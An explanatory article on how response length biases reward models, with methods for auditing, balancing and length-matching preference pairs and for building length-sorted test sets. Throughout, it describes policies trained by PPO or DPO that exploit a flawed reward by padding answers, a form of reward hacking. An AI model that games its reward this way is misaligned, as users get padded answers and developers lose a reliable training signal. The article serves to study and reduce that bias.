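# Balancing and matching response length in preference data for reward models

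## How response length gets into a reward model

Length balancing and length matching are ways of preparing the data used to train a reward model, a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and gives the response a single score. Developers use these scores to train chatbots and other language models towards answers that people like. The reward model learns from comparisons between answers, and in many datasets the preferred answer is somewhat more often the longer one. Reward models learn this pattern, and the language models trained against them start to write longer answers, whether or not the question needs them.

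Preference data consists of preference pairs. Each pair has one prompt, two responses, and a label that marks one response as chosen and the other as rejected. The label may come from a paid annotator, votes on a website, or another AI model.

### From pairs to scores

A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer puts out one number instead of a prediction of the next word. The data hold only comparisons, so nothing in them fixes what number a response deserves. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, supplies the link. It makes the probability that response y⁺ beats response y⁻ depend on the difference between their scores r:

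$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Training then adjusts the network to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimising the average loss over the N pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+) - r(x_i,y_i^-)\big)$$

The loss on a pair is 0.69 when the two responses score the same, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by two points, and 2.13 when it trails by two points.

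This formula does not depend on why a response was preferred. Any feature of the text that helps predict the label lowers the loss, and length is easy to compute. Suppose a network can detect only which response is longer, and the longer response wins 60% of the time. The network minimizes its loss by scoring the longer response 0.41 points higher in every pair, which lowers the average loss from 0.693 to 0.673. The reduction is small, but the same rule applies to any prompt, whereas the signs of a correct or useful answer vary from question to question.

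### What the scores are for

The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), most often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy, meaning the language model under training, writes a response, the reward model scores it, and PPO shifts the policy towards responses that score well. A penalty holds the policy near its starting point. The quantity to maximise is the expected reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of the starting model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the known solution to this problem:

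$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Here π_ref is the starting model. Small flaws in a reward model matter because the reward is in an exponent. With β at 0.04, if adding an empty sentence to a response raises its reward by 0.1 points, the probability of the longer version relative to the shorter one grows about twelvefold. Real training runs stop short of this optimum, but they move towards it.

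Best-of-n selection involves no training. The language model writes n responses to a prompt, and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) use eight responses in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, though a reward model can still supply the labels. Zhao and colleagues took 8,000 existing pairs, scored both responses in each, and labeled the higher-scoring one as chosen. Any length bias in the reward model then becomes part of the policy's training data.

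### Length bias and the wish for fuller answers

Length bias is a reward model's tendency to score longer responses higher when the extra length adds no quality. That last condition is hard to apply because extra length often does add quality. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by using school mathematics, where a solution can get longer without becoming any more or less correct. They took correct solutions averaging 171 words, had a language model pad them to 477, and compared both versions with incorrect solutions of ordinary length. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct solution equally often whether or not it is padded. Their standard requires only that length make no difference to the reward once correctness is fixed.

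Outside mathematics, the two are harder to separate. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 responses that 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100. Among responses to the same prompt, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, the largest association of the twelve text features measured. Raters also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative. An automatic search of written comments found that 24% of participants had asked at some point for a longer or more detailed answer and 7% for a shorter one. The true shares are higher, because the search missed most indirect requests. The median response was only 57 words long, so this preference may not extend to answers of several hundred words. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings.

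So a reward model that ignored length completely would lose useful information, but it should not reward padding. Models and people differ in how they treat padding. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite responses so that one feature increased while the rest stayed as constant as possible. Preference models (reward models, and language models acting as judges) favoured the more verbose version 60.1% of the time. Across the five features tested in isolation, including length, the average correlation was −0.12 with human choices, indicating mild dislike, and +0.36 with the choices of a strong reward model.

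### The 2023 diagnosis

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) shaped the current understanding of the problem, though its models are small by today's standards. The study trained reward models and policies from Llama-7B on three collections of preference pairs. WebGPT contains long answers to open questions, labelled by humans. Stack contains technical answers from StackExchange, labelled by upvotes. RLCD contains synthetic conversations in which a language model wrote both responses, under instructions that made one of them worse.

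For each collection they computed the length-heuristic accuracy, the share of pairs that one labels correctly by always picking the longer response. They then measured the reward-length correlation on eight responses from the same model to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. The main results of Singhal and colleagues were these:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-heuristic accuracy | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
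| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Reward-length correlation | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean response length before and after PPO (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of PPO's reward gain unrelated to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

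It is roughly right to read the first and third rows as a mild imbalance that training amplified into a strong one, but the two numbers are on different scales. A correlation doesn't measure the size of an effect: a reward model whose score was just a hundredth of a point per token would correlate perfectly with length. The 0.72 means that when a policy produces several answers to one WebGPT question, length accounts for about half of the variation in their scores. PPO and best-of-n selection act on exactly these comparisons.

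WebGPT has the weakest imbalance but the strongest correlation, so the imbalance cannot be the whole cause. To look for other causes, Singhal and colleagues trained each reward model for five epochs (passes through the data) and recorded how much higher the chosen response scored than the rejected one in every training pair. The gap stayed near zero for most pairs, which suggests that the models learned little from them. When a model strongly favored one response, it was usually the longer one, whether that response was the chosen or the rejected one. They interpret this to mean that reward models rely on length when the data offer few other features they can learn. WebGPT fits this explanation, since its reward model beat the length heuristic by less than six points. With only three data sets, the explanation is plausible but not established.

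The fifth row comes from a comparison within length buckets. Singhal and colleagues sorted outputs from the starting model and the PPO-trained policy into buckets 20 tokens wide, took the difference in average reward within each bucket, and averaged those differences, weighted by the number of outputs. This measures the gain that remains when length hardly changes. On WebGPT it was 0.02 points of a total gain of 0.82, or 2%. That figure is uncertain because PPO lengthened the answers so much that few buckets held outputs from both models. A second run with a KL penalty three times as strong kept the lengths closer together, and the share was 15.1% of a much smaller total gain of 0.20. In both runs, most of the improvement on WebGPT came from longer answers. Stack looks better partly because its starting model already wrote close to the token limit, so its answers could not grow much.

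The last experiment removed the learned reward altogether. In its place Singhal and colleagues put a formula that knows nothing but the number of tokens:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward peaks at a target length L of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Policies trained on this reward beat the starting model about as often as policies trained on the learned reward, as the last two rows of the table show.

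The judges were simulated annotators built on OpenAI models, which may themselves favour length. To test a simpler way of getting long answers, Singhal and colleagues sampled eight from the starting model and kept the longest. On WebGPT this won only 48% of comparisons, even though its answers averaged 141 tokens against 118 for the length-trained policy. On RLCD it won 52%, again with longer answers than that policy, so the judges were not simply counting words. They suspect that the KL penalty discourages repetitive filler, so the policy reaches the target length through more descriptive writing. When they removed the penalty, the length-trained policy's win rates on WebGPT and RLCD did drop, to 53% and 51%. The result is still a concern for reward modelling, because on this evaluation a learned model of human preference could not be distinguished from a reward that only counts tokens.

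### Why attention turned to the data

Singhal and colleagues first tried to fix the problem during PPO. They strengthened the KL penalty, left out overlong responses, subtracted a length penalty from the reward and rescaled the reward. These changes often made answers much shorter than under standard PPO, but Singhal and colleagues summarized them as still longer than the starting model's. The reward was always lower than under standard PPO, and some runs failed to raise it at all. DPO, which uses the same preference pairs without a reward model, also lengthened the answers, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT.

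A side experiment also supports this. A reward model trained on pairs labelled for harmlessness had a correlation with length of about −0.3, presumably because refusals are short, and PPO against it did not lengthen the answers. Using different preferences had reversed the sign of the correlation, so the paper's proposed remedies include changes to the preference data itself, such as balancing it by discarding some pairs in which the longer response was chosen.

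Newer work confirms much of this. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit for measuring which traits human feedback encourages, shows that people tended to choose the more verbose response in all three data sets it compares. Zhao and colleagues trained standard reward models on dialogue data from Anthropic, where the chosen response is the longer one in 58% of test pairs. Their model built on Qwen2.5-7B correctly preferred the chosen response in 80.7% of pairs where that response was longer and 56.9% where it was shorter. For Gemma2-9B, the figures were 80.9% and 47.6%, the second of which is below chance.

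However, length bias no longer always favours longer responses. Fein and colleagues found a significant effect of length in all five reward models they tested with the mathematics problems. An older model, built on DeBERTa, gave padded solutions higher scores. Several recent models gave them lower scores, and even scored short wrong answers above long correct ones. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the bias towards verbosity. This overcorrection is good evidence that changing the data changes the bias.

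In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) conclude that if the bias comes from the training data, the data are the natural place to intervene. To show how much curation this can take, they cite a recent series of reward models that used 26 million pairs picked from a pool of 40 million.

A reward model's scores can correlate with response length even when the chosen responses in its training data are shorter on average. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a standard reward model on a public dataset in which chosen responses averaged 623 tokens and rejected ones 707, with the prompt included. Its scores still had a correlation of 0.533 with length on a separate benchmark. Li and colleagues attribute this to the Bradley-Terry objective, which they say picks up simple patterns. The correlation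 may also come partly from the preference training that the starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had already received, or from differences between prompts. The averages may also be misleading, since a minority of very long rejected responses can raise the rejected mean even if the longer response wins most of the comparisons.

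## Measuring the imbalance and deciding how much of it to remove

Dataset averages can hide a length imbalance, so an audit has to compare lengths within each pair. This requires only the preference data and a short script. Deciding what to do about an imbalance is harder, because the longer answer in some pairs may really be better.

### What to count

Only the response should count towards length, since both responses in a pair follow the same prompt. It is easy to include the prompt by mistake when a dataset stores whole conversations. HH-RLHF, a public collection from Anthropic with 160,800 training pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness, holds two complete dialogues per pair, which usually differ only in the last reply. In one pair about drinking alcohol, the chosen dialogue has roughly 180 words and the rejected one 150, while the last replies have 50 and 20. Counting the whole dialogues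 leaves the difference at 30 words but lowers the ratio from 2.5 to 1.2.

Oprea and Bâra (2026) audited this collection in *Preference learning in shades of gray*. The chosen side averaged 956 characters and the rejected side 940, with medians of 739 and 716. The mean difference within a pair was about 16 characters, or 3 words, and most differences were close to zero. The longest text on both sides had 10,991 characters, which suggests that the counts include the shared conversation. Including it would not change the 16-character difference, but would make it a smaller share of the measured length than of the replies alone.

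The choice of unit matters less, as long as it stays the same throughout. Tokens are the best default, because the reward model takes tokens as input and developers set length limits in tokens. But each model family splits text differently, so a difference of 20 tokens under one tokenizer may be 25 under another. Word counts are easier to interpret but work badly for code and for languages written without spaces. Character counts work everywhere, though web addresses and table markup inflate them. If training cuts off long responses, the audit should measure their length after the cut, since the rest never reaches the reward model.

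Length differences can also be measured in tokens or as ratios, and a dataset that is balanced in tokens can remain unbalanced in ratios. Suppose one pair has a chosen response of 40 tokens and a rejected one of 20, and another has 200 and 220. The differences of +20 and −20 tokens cancel out, but the ratios don't, because the first chosen response is twice as long as the rejected one and the second is only 9% shorter. Plotting both measures is useful if response lengths vary widely.

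### From length differences to length-heuristic accuracy

The next step is to plot a histogram of the length differences, chosen minus rejected. Bins of 10 tokens are a reasonable start, and Singhal and colleagues used this width when they balanced their data. In length-balanced data, the histogram is symmetric around zero. For example, the chosen response is 20 tokens longer in as many pairs as it is 20 tokens shorter.

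Symmetry is a stricter condition than a mean of zero. Imagine ten pairs, nine with a chosen response 20 tokens longer and one with a chosen response 180 tokens shorter. The mean difference is zero, yet always picking the longer response gets nine of the ten right. This is why the audit also needs the length-heuristic accuracy:

$$A = \frac{N_{\text{longer chosen}} + \tfrac{1}{2} N_{\text{equal length}}}{N}$$

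Pairs whose two responses are equal in length count as half, the average result of breaking the tie at random. They can also be left out, but then the audit should report how many there were. Very long responses can't distort the value because it depends only on which response in each pair is longer.

HH-RLHF shows why both numbers are necessary. The mean difference is only 3 words, but in the Anthropic dialogue data that Zhao and colleagues used, the longer response won 58% of test pairs. Oprea and Bâra also found that length carried usable information, since the accuracy of their best text-based reward model rose from 72% to 75% when they added response length as a separate input. They describe the length bias in the data as modest, which is fair for the average pair, but a reward model can exploit a small regularity if it holds across many pairs.

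The accuracy needs an error margin, especially for small slices of the data. Its standard error is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{N}}$$

The standard error is 0.35 percentage points for the 19,600 WebGPT comparisons, so the 55.7% there is far from chance. For a slice of 400 pairs it is 2.5 points, and a result of 53% would be weak evidence of an imbalance. If many pairs share a prompt, the true uncertainty is larger because those pairs are not independent.

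A single accuracy for the whole dataset isn't enough either. Longer responses might win 60% of the pairs that differ by less than 50 tokens and 40% of those that differ by more. If there are equal numbers of both, the overall accuracy is 50%, but a reward model could still learn to favour somewhat longer answers and penalise much longer ones. Computing the accuracy separately for each bin of the length-difference histogram would show both patterns.

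### Repeating the count by source and prompt type

Most large preference collections combine several sources, and the imbalance can differ in size and even direction between them. For example, half the pairs in a dataset might concern helpfulness and half harmful requests. If the longer response wins 65% of the first half and 40% of the second, because refusals are short, the overall figure is 52.5%, which is close to balanced. But a reward model's input includes the prompt, so it can still learn to favour longer responses to ordinary questions and shorter ones to harmful requests. Randomly discarding a few pairs in which the longer response won, until the overall figure reaches 50%, would leave most of both patterns in place.

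The audit should repeat every count for each source, and within each source for each type of prompt. Useful types include mathematics, code, factual questions, advice, creative writing and requests that call for a refusal. Prompts that ask for a particular length ("in one sentence") should form a separate group, since length is part of the task. The audit should also separate labels by how they were produced, because human annotators, voters and AI judges may have different preferences.

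Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) compared the lengths of chosen and rejected responses in 14 widely used preference datasets and found that the chosen ones were generally longer. Their paper, *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, is the broadest survey of this kind and covers WebGPT, Reddit answers, votes from a chatbot comparison site, and several collections with AI-generated labels.

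The 14 datasets overlap, so they provide narrower evidence than 14 independent datasets would. Two are versions of the same cleaned edition of UltraFeedback, a collection of AI-rated answers, and at least three others are mixtures of existing datasets. Bias in human labelling, which is how Hu and colleagues interpret the pattern, can't fully explain it. In one of the 14, a version of Anthropic's data, GPT-4 answers replace the preferred responses, and in another, a reward model supplied the labels. Longer chosen responses in those two may reflect GPT-4's writing style or the reward model's scoring rather than human preferences. The survey shows that longer chosen responses are common enough to check for, but it doesn't identify the cause, so a developer can't assume that a new dataset has the same imbalance for the same reason.

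### Which pairs the reward model learns from

Counts weight every pair equally, even though pairs affect training differently. Singhal and colleagues therefore trained a reward model and recorded, for each pair, the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one throughout training. They averaged these differences over all epochs except the first, when scores are still noisy. A large positive average indicates a confident prediction that matches the label, and a large negative one indicates a confident prediction that contradicts it. They then sorted the pairs into bins by this average and calculated the length-heuristic accuracy in each bin.

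The accuracy rose steadily with the model's confidence in the label. It would have been similar in every bin if length played no special role.

The strongest evidence that the model relies on length comes from its confident errors, the pairs in which it firmly preferred the rejected response. Its confident correct predictions could favour longer responses simply because good answers in the data were long. That explanation is harder to apply to confident errors that also favour the longer response, unless many of those labels are wrong. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT, which a developer would have judged the least urgent case from length-heuristic accuracy alone.

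This step also shows whether the imbalance affects a particular model. A larger network may learn enough other features from the same data that its confidence no longer correlates with length. The step requires one ordinary training run, which most developers already do as a baseline.

### Two ways for length to gain weight

If the audit finds an imbalance, whether to remove all of it and make the histogram symmetric depends on how length enters the reward. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) model this mathematically in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. They describe each response by a list of numerical features, some of which determine its quality while others are irrelevant, and assume that its score is a weighted sum of those features. They mainly study DPO, but the same analysis covers ordinary reward models, whose loss is a special case.

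Let d be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one, and w the weights that training has to find. Two summaries of the data determine the result:

$$m = \mathbb{E}[d], \qquad S = \mathbb{E}[d\,d^\top]$$

The vector m holds the mean difference in each feature between winner and loser. The matrix S holds the second moments of these differences, with the average square of each difference on the diagonal and the average product of each pair of differences elsewhere. Unlike variances, second moments are calculated without subtracting the mean.

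At the minimum of the Bradley-Terry loss, the average of (1 − σ(w·d)) d is zero. While the score differences w·d are small, 1 − σ(w·d) is close to 1/2 − w·d/4. Substituting this gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,m = \tfrac{1}{4}\,S\,w \quad\Longrightarrow\quad w = 2\,S^{-1} m$$

With just two features, quality q and length ℓ, the weight on length is

$$w_\ell = \frac{2\,(S_{qq}\, m_\ell - S_{q\ell}\, m_q)}{S_{qq}\, S_{\ell\ell} - S_{q\ell}^2}$$

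The numerator contains the two channels that Moya and colleagues identify. The term with m_ℓ is the mean channel, through which length gains weight if winners are longer on average. The term with S_qℓ is the correlation channel, which shifts some of the effect of quality to the length weight if quality and length are correlated. Balancing acts directly on m_ℓ but doesn't necessarily remove S_qℓ, so length can keep a nonzero weight after its mean difference has reached zero.

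S_qℓ depends only on the responses, while the mean length difference m_ℓ also depends on how they are labeled. Swapping the labels of a pair reverses the sign of both its quality difference and its length difference, so their product stays the same. S_qℓ is therefore positive if better responses tend to be longer, whoever labels them.

### An example with two features

Suppose that quality and length differences are scaled so that their second moments are 1, and that the average product of the two is 0.3. Better answers thus tend to be longer. Winners are better by 0.5 on average, and a developer has balanced the data so that the mean length difference is 0:

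$$w = 2 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1.10 \\ -0.33 \end{pmatrix}$$

A reward model trained on the balanced data penalises length. Better answers tend to be longer, so we would expect winners to be somewhat longer than losers, but in the balanced data they are not. Among answers of equal quality, the shorter one must therefore have won more often, and the model learns to prefer it.

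If the mean length difference is 0.15 instead of 0, the numerator becomes 0.15 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0, so the length weight is 0 and the quality weight is 1.00. We would expect a difference of 0.15 from annotators who ignore length, because winners are better by 0.5 and each unit of quality in these data comes with 0.3 units of length.

Moya and colleagues prove that an irrelevant feature almost always receives some weight if it has a nonzero mean difference or is correlated with quality. The only exception is an exact cancellation, which they treat as a coincidence. This is correct if m and S can vary independently, but the labels link them. If labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and depend only on quality, and the reward model can measure quality fully, the two terms cancel and length gets no weight, however strongly length and quality are correlated. So if a reward model does have a length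 bias, one of these conditions must fail, either because annotators favour length or because the reward model can't fully measure quality.

### The same imbalance with three different causes

The formula changes only the mean length difference. Discarding pairs changes the other quantities too, so a case simple enough to solve exactly is a useful check on the conclusion. In this example, there are 1,000 pairs, and in each pair one answer is better by a fixed amount and one is longer by a fixed amount. The better answer is chosen 75% of the time. The longer answer is chosen in 575 pairs and rejected in 425, so the length heuristic has an accuracy of 57.5%. A developer balances the data by discarding 150 longer-chosen pairs at random.

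Three different situations fit this description. In the first two, the better answer is longer in 65% of pairs and annotators judge only quality, so the longer answer wins 0.75 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 57.5% of the time. These two differ in whether the reward model can detect quality. In the third, the better answer is equally likely to be longer or shorter, but annotators favour length, so the better answer wins 82.5% of the time when it is longer and 67.5% when it is shorter.

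| | Annotators judge quality; model detects it | Annotators judge quality; model sees only length | Annotators favour length; model detects quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer is the longer one | 65% | 65% | 50% |
| Better answer wins | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Longer answer wins | 57.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% |
| Reward for being longer, all pairs | 0 | +0.30 | +0.41 |
| Reward for being longer, after balancing | −0.30 | 0 | +0.11 |

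The last two rows give the number of points that the fitted reward model adds to the longer answer, other things being equal. They don't rely on the small-margin approximation. The columns start from different values, but balancing lowers the number by 0.30 in every column, because discarding multiplies the odds of a win for the longer answer by 425/575, and the natural logarithm of that fraction is −0.30.

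In the first column, balancing creates a bias against length in a reward model that had no length bias. Where length is the model's only input, balancing removes all of the bias but leaves the model no basis for choosing between answers. Where annotators favour length, balancing removes about three quarters of the bias. The rest remains because in most of the discarded pairs the winning answer was both better and longer, so in the remaining data the better answer is slightly more often the shorter one.

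All three situations produce the same histogram and the same length-heuristic accuracy, so auditing lengths and labels cannot distinguish them. Real datasets and models mix the three. As reward models get better at recognising quality, they should move from the middle column towards the outer ones, and balancing that suited a weak model may overcorrect a strong one. This would fit the penalty on longer correct solutions that Fein and colleagues found in several recent reward models.

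### How far to trust the theory

The formula for the weights assumes small score differences. Moya and colleagues report that the underlying approximation has an error of less than 0.02 for differences up to 1 and less than 0.12 for differences up to 2. The largest difference in the first example is 1.43, so the −0.33 is approximate. In their simulations, the formula underestimated the weights when score differences were large, and rescaling all the weights by the same factor restored the fit. The approximation therefore gives the direction of a bias more reliably than its size.

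Another assumption is that the features are fixed and enter the score additively. A neural reward model learns its own features and can score length differently depending on the prompt, so it might reward extra length in an explanation but penalise it in a translation. A single length weight would average these effects, which is another reason to audit and set targets by prompt type.

Moya and colleagues showed that the problem also occurs outside the linear model. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with DPO to choose between two hotels. The labels depended only on things that mattered to the guest, such as price, distance and star rating. In the training data, irrelevant details such as lobby size and number of employees were positively correlated with true quality. The model chose correctly in 92% of new pairs with the same correlation, but in only 74% when the correlation was removed and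 64% when it was reversed.

A formula produced the labels, so annotator bias played no part here. The most likely explanation is a milder form of the one in the table's middle column. The model had to work out a hotel's quality from several facts and the guest's needs, and the irrelevant details were easier to use instead. A reward model that can't tell whether an answer is correct can rely on length in the same way. But the hotel data are an extreme case, because the irrelevant details tracked quality almost perfectly, which response length never does.

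More data of the same kind doesn't help. In a test with a small neural network, accuracy on pairs with a reversed relation stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Selective Tie Learning* that either the training objective or the examples have to change.

### How much of the imbalance comes from quality

To choose a target, a developer needs to know how often the better answer is the longer one. Hu and colleagues found evidence that it often is for open-ended questions. They asked GPT-4 for concise and detailed answers to 805 instructions and compared each with GPT-4's ordinary answer. In a study with 25 professionals and researchers from the technology industry, the concise answers won 10.8% of comparisons and the detailed ones won 61.6%.

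Hu and colleagues argue that people prefer longer answers for the information they contain, not for their length. Their best evidence is that answers repeating the same text three times won less than half of their comparisons against the originals. Answers with long, unrelated digressions also did badly. GPT-4 judged both tests, so they are weaker evidence about what people prefer.

The relation between length and preference also isn't a straight line. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write answers in five length ranges and compared them with its ordinary answers, again with GPT-4 as judge:

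| Average length (words) | 146 | 355 | 541 | 708 | 913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 20.7% | 47.3% | 62.6% | 71.2% | 67.0% |

The ordinary answers averaged 364 words. Extra length helped up to about 700 words and then began to hurt. A target for the whole dataset would not account for this, since it treats an increase from 150 to 350 words the same as one from 700 to 900.

When Hu and colleagues compared the concise answers with reference answers from the same 200-word range, human judges chose the concise ones 29.6% of the time, up from 10.8%. Closer lengths thus removed about half of the gap to an even 50% split. The rest may be due to information missing from the concise answers, or these answers may still have been shorter than their references, because 200 words is a wide range for short texts.

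### Setting a target

The example with 1,000 pairs suggests a way to calculate a target. Let a be the share of pairs in which the better answer wins, and b the share in which the better answer is the longer one. If annotators paid no attention to length, the longer answer would win this share of pairs:

$$A^* = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

This is the imbalance that quality alone explains. It is 57.5% when a is 75% and b is 65%. When b is 50%, it is 50% for any a, so ordinary balancing has the right target. When b is 55% and a is still 75%, it is 52.5%, which is close enough to 50% that the difference hardly matters. The formula assumes that annotators are equally reliable whether the better answer is longer or shorter, and that the reward model can detect quality. If the reward model can't, it will learn to favour length even from an imbalance that quality fully explains, so a target closer to 50%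 is safer.

Estimating a and b requires a judgment of quality that doesn't depend on length. In mathematics and code, a developer can get this by checking answers and running tests. A few hundred pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer are enough for a rough estimate of how often the correct one is longer. Open-ended questions require careful human judges, whose own preference for length may affect their judgments. That would raise the estimate of b and make the target too lenient. In that case it makes sense to calculate A* for a range of values and see whether the decision changes.

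A dataset can therefore have different targets for different types of prompt. For mathematics problems in which correct and incorrect solutions are equally long, any imbalance is suspect, so a target of 50% is appropriate. For requests for advice, a fuller answer may well be more useful, so removing all of the imbalance risks teaching the model to prefer thin answers. Prompts that specify a length are best left out of the balancing, because the right length depends on the instruction.

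Length-matched data avoid the choice of a target, but a preference for longer answers that the reward model inherited from its starting model can survive training on them. If both responses in every pair have the same length, any weight on length fits the data equally well, so training neither encourages nor corrects such a preference. Correcting it requires pairs that differ in length. Adding pairs of equally good answers with different lengths and random labels meets this need without requiring anyone to set a target.

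## Building a test set sorted by length

Developers should build the test set before they discard or reweight any training pairs. If they filter the whole collection first and then set part of it aside for testing, the test pairs will have gone through the same filter. The test results will then be little help in judging how a reward model handles the kinds of pairs that the filter removed. Developers also can't compare two filtering methods this way, because each method produces a different test set.

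It is safer to set aside test prompts from the original data, train a standard reward model on the unmodified remainder, and record its test results as the baseline. All later models are then tested on the same pairs. The data should be split by prompt, with every response to a prompt on the same side, because a model trained on a response may have memorized its label.

### Why one accuracy figure misleads

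Reward models are usually evaluated by accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model scores the chosen response higher. In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 pairs, the chosen response is longer in 600 and shorter in 400. Model A is right in 70% of each group, or 700 pairs. Model B is right in 85% of the first group and 50% of the second, or 510 + 200 = 710 pairs. Model B has the higher accuracy, yet it does no better than chance when the chosen response is shorter. If the two groups are weighted equally, model A averages 70% and model B 67.5%.

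Let p be the share of test pairs in which the chosen response is longer. If a length bias raises accuracy by δ points on these pairs and lowers it by δ points on the others, overall accuracy changes by (2p − 1)δ points. With p at 0.58 and δ at 10, the biased model gains 1.6 points, which is enough to decide which version a developer keeps.

General benchmarks can miss the problem too. Fein and colleagues corrected several reward models by removing the direction in their internal activations that separates verbose from concise answers. One of them, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scored 85.4% on the general benchmark RewardBench 2 both before and after the correction, although the share of padded correct solutions it ranked above wrong ones rose from 71.0% to 81.4%.

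### Splitting held-out pairs by which response is longer

The easiest way to evaluate by length is to report accuracy separately for pairs where the chosen response is longer and pairs where it is shorter, which requires no new responses or labels. Zhao and colleagues did this with about 5,000 test pairs of Anthropic dialogue data, comparing a standard reward model with three that correct for length. The first uses a length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each token. The second, ODIN, gives the model separate outputs for length and quality. The third, their own FiMi-RM, trains a small network to predict the reward from length alone, then trains the reward model to fit the labels while staying uncorrelated with that prediction. None of the three changes the data, but the same test would work for methods that do.

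| | All pairs | Longer-chosen | Shorter-chosen | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% | 69.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% | 69.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.7% |
| Gemma2-9B, standard | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% | 64.2% |
| Gemma2-9B, length penalty | 67.3% | 79.4% | 51.8% | 65.6% |
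| Gemma2-9B, ODIN | 67.8% | 76.8% | 56.7% | 66.8% |
| Gemma2-9B, FiMi-RM | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% | 67.7% |

On Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM has the lowest overall accuracy of the four but the highest average across the two groups. The differences are under a point. On Gemma2-9B, the average rises by 3.5 points, and the gap between the groups shrinks from 33 points to 3.

Equal accuracy in the longer-chosen and shorter-chosen groups is not always the right goal. Zhao and colleagues treat closer accuracies as a sign of better balance, which is reasonable for a gap as large as Gemma's. But in the 1,000 pairs from the previous section, annotators judge only quality and pick the better answer 75% of the time, and the better answer is the longer one in 65% of pairs. A reward model that always recognises the better answer and ignores length would agree with 85% of the labels in the longer-chosen group and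 only 62% in the shorter-chosen group. This gap comes from labelling errors. Because better answers are mostly longer in these data, labels that favour the shorter answer are wrong 38% of the time, compared with 15% for labels that favour the longer one.

This perfect model has a gap of 23 points, almost as large as the standard Qwen model's in the table. If instead annotators favour length, and the better answer is as likely to be shorter as longer, the same perfect model gets 72% on longer-chosen pairs and 79% on shorter-chosen ones. The gap therefore depends on the labels as well as the reward model. It is most useful for comparing models on the same pairs, and it measures bias much better if someone has checked the labels, for example by running the code or verifying the final answer.

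Using only two groups also ignores how much longer the longer response is. Five groups are more informative: chosen response more than 50% longer, chosen 10–50% longer, lengths within 10%, rejected 10–50% longer, and rejected more than 50% longer. The middle group is length-matched, so its accuracy shows how well the model judges when length is almost no help. If accuracy falls steadily from the first group to the last, the model probably relies on length, though the same caution about labels applies.

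A developer who uses a generative reward model, which writes out a verdict, should sort the test pairs by the average length of their two responses as well as by the difference in length. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for judging long responses, found that accuracy was strongly related to response length for generative models but not for classifiers, which return a score.

### How many pairs each group needs

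The standard error formula for length-heuristic accuracy also works here, with A as the reward model's accuracy in a group and N as the number of pairs in that group. In the data of Zhao and colleagues, 58% of 5,000 pairs gives roughly 2,900 longer-chosen and 2,100 shorter-chosen ones. For the standard Qwen model:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.807 \times 0.193}{2900}} \approx 0.7 \text{ points}, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.569 \times 0.431}{2100}} \approx 1.1 \text{ points}$$

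The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, about 1.3 points. The 23.8-point gap is far larger than chance would explain, and so is its reduction to 7.9 points under FiMi-RM.

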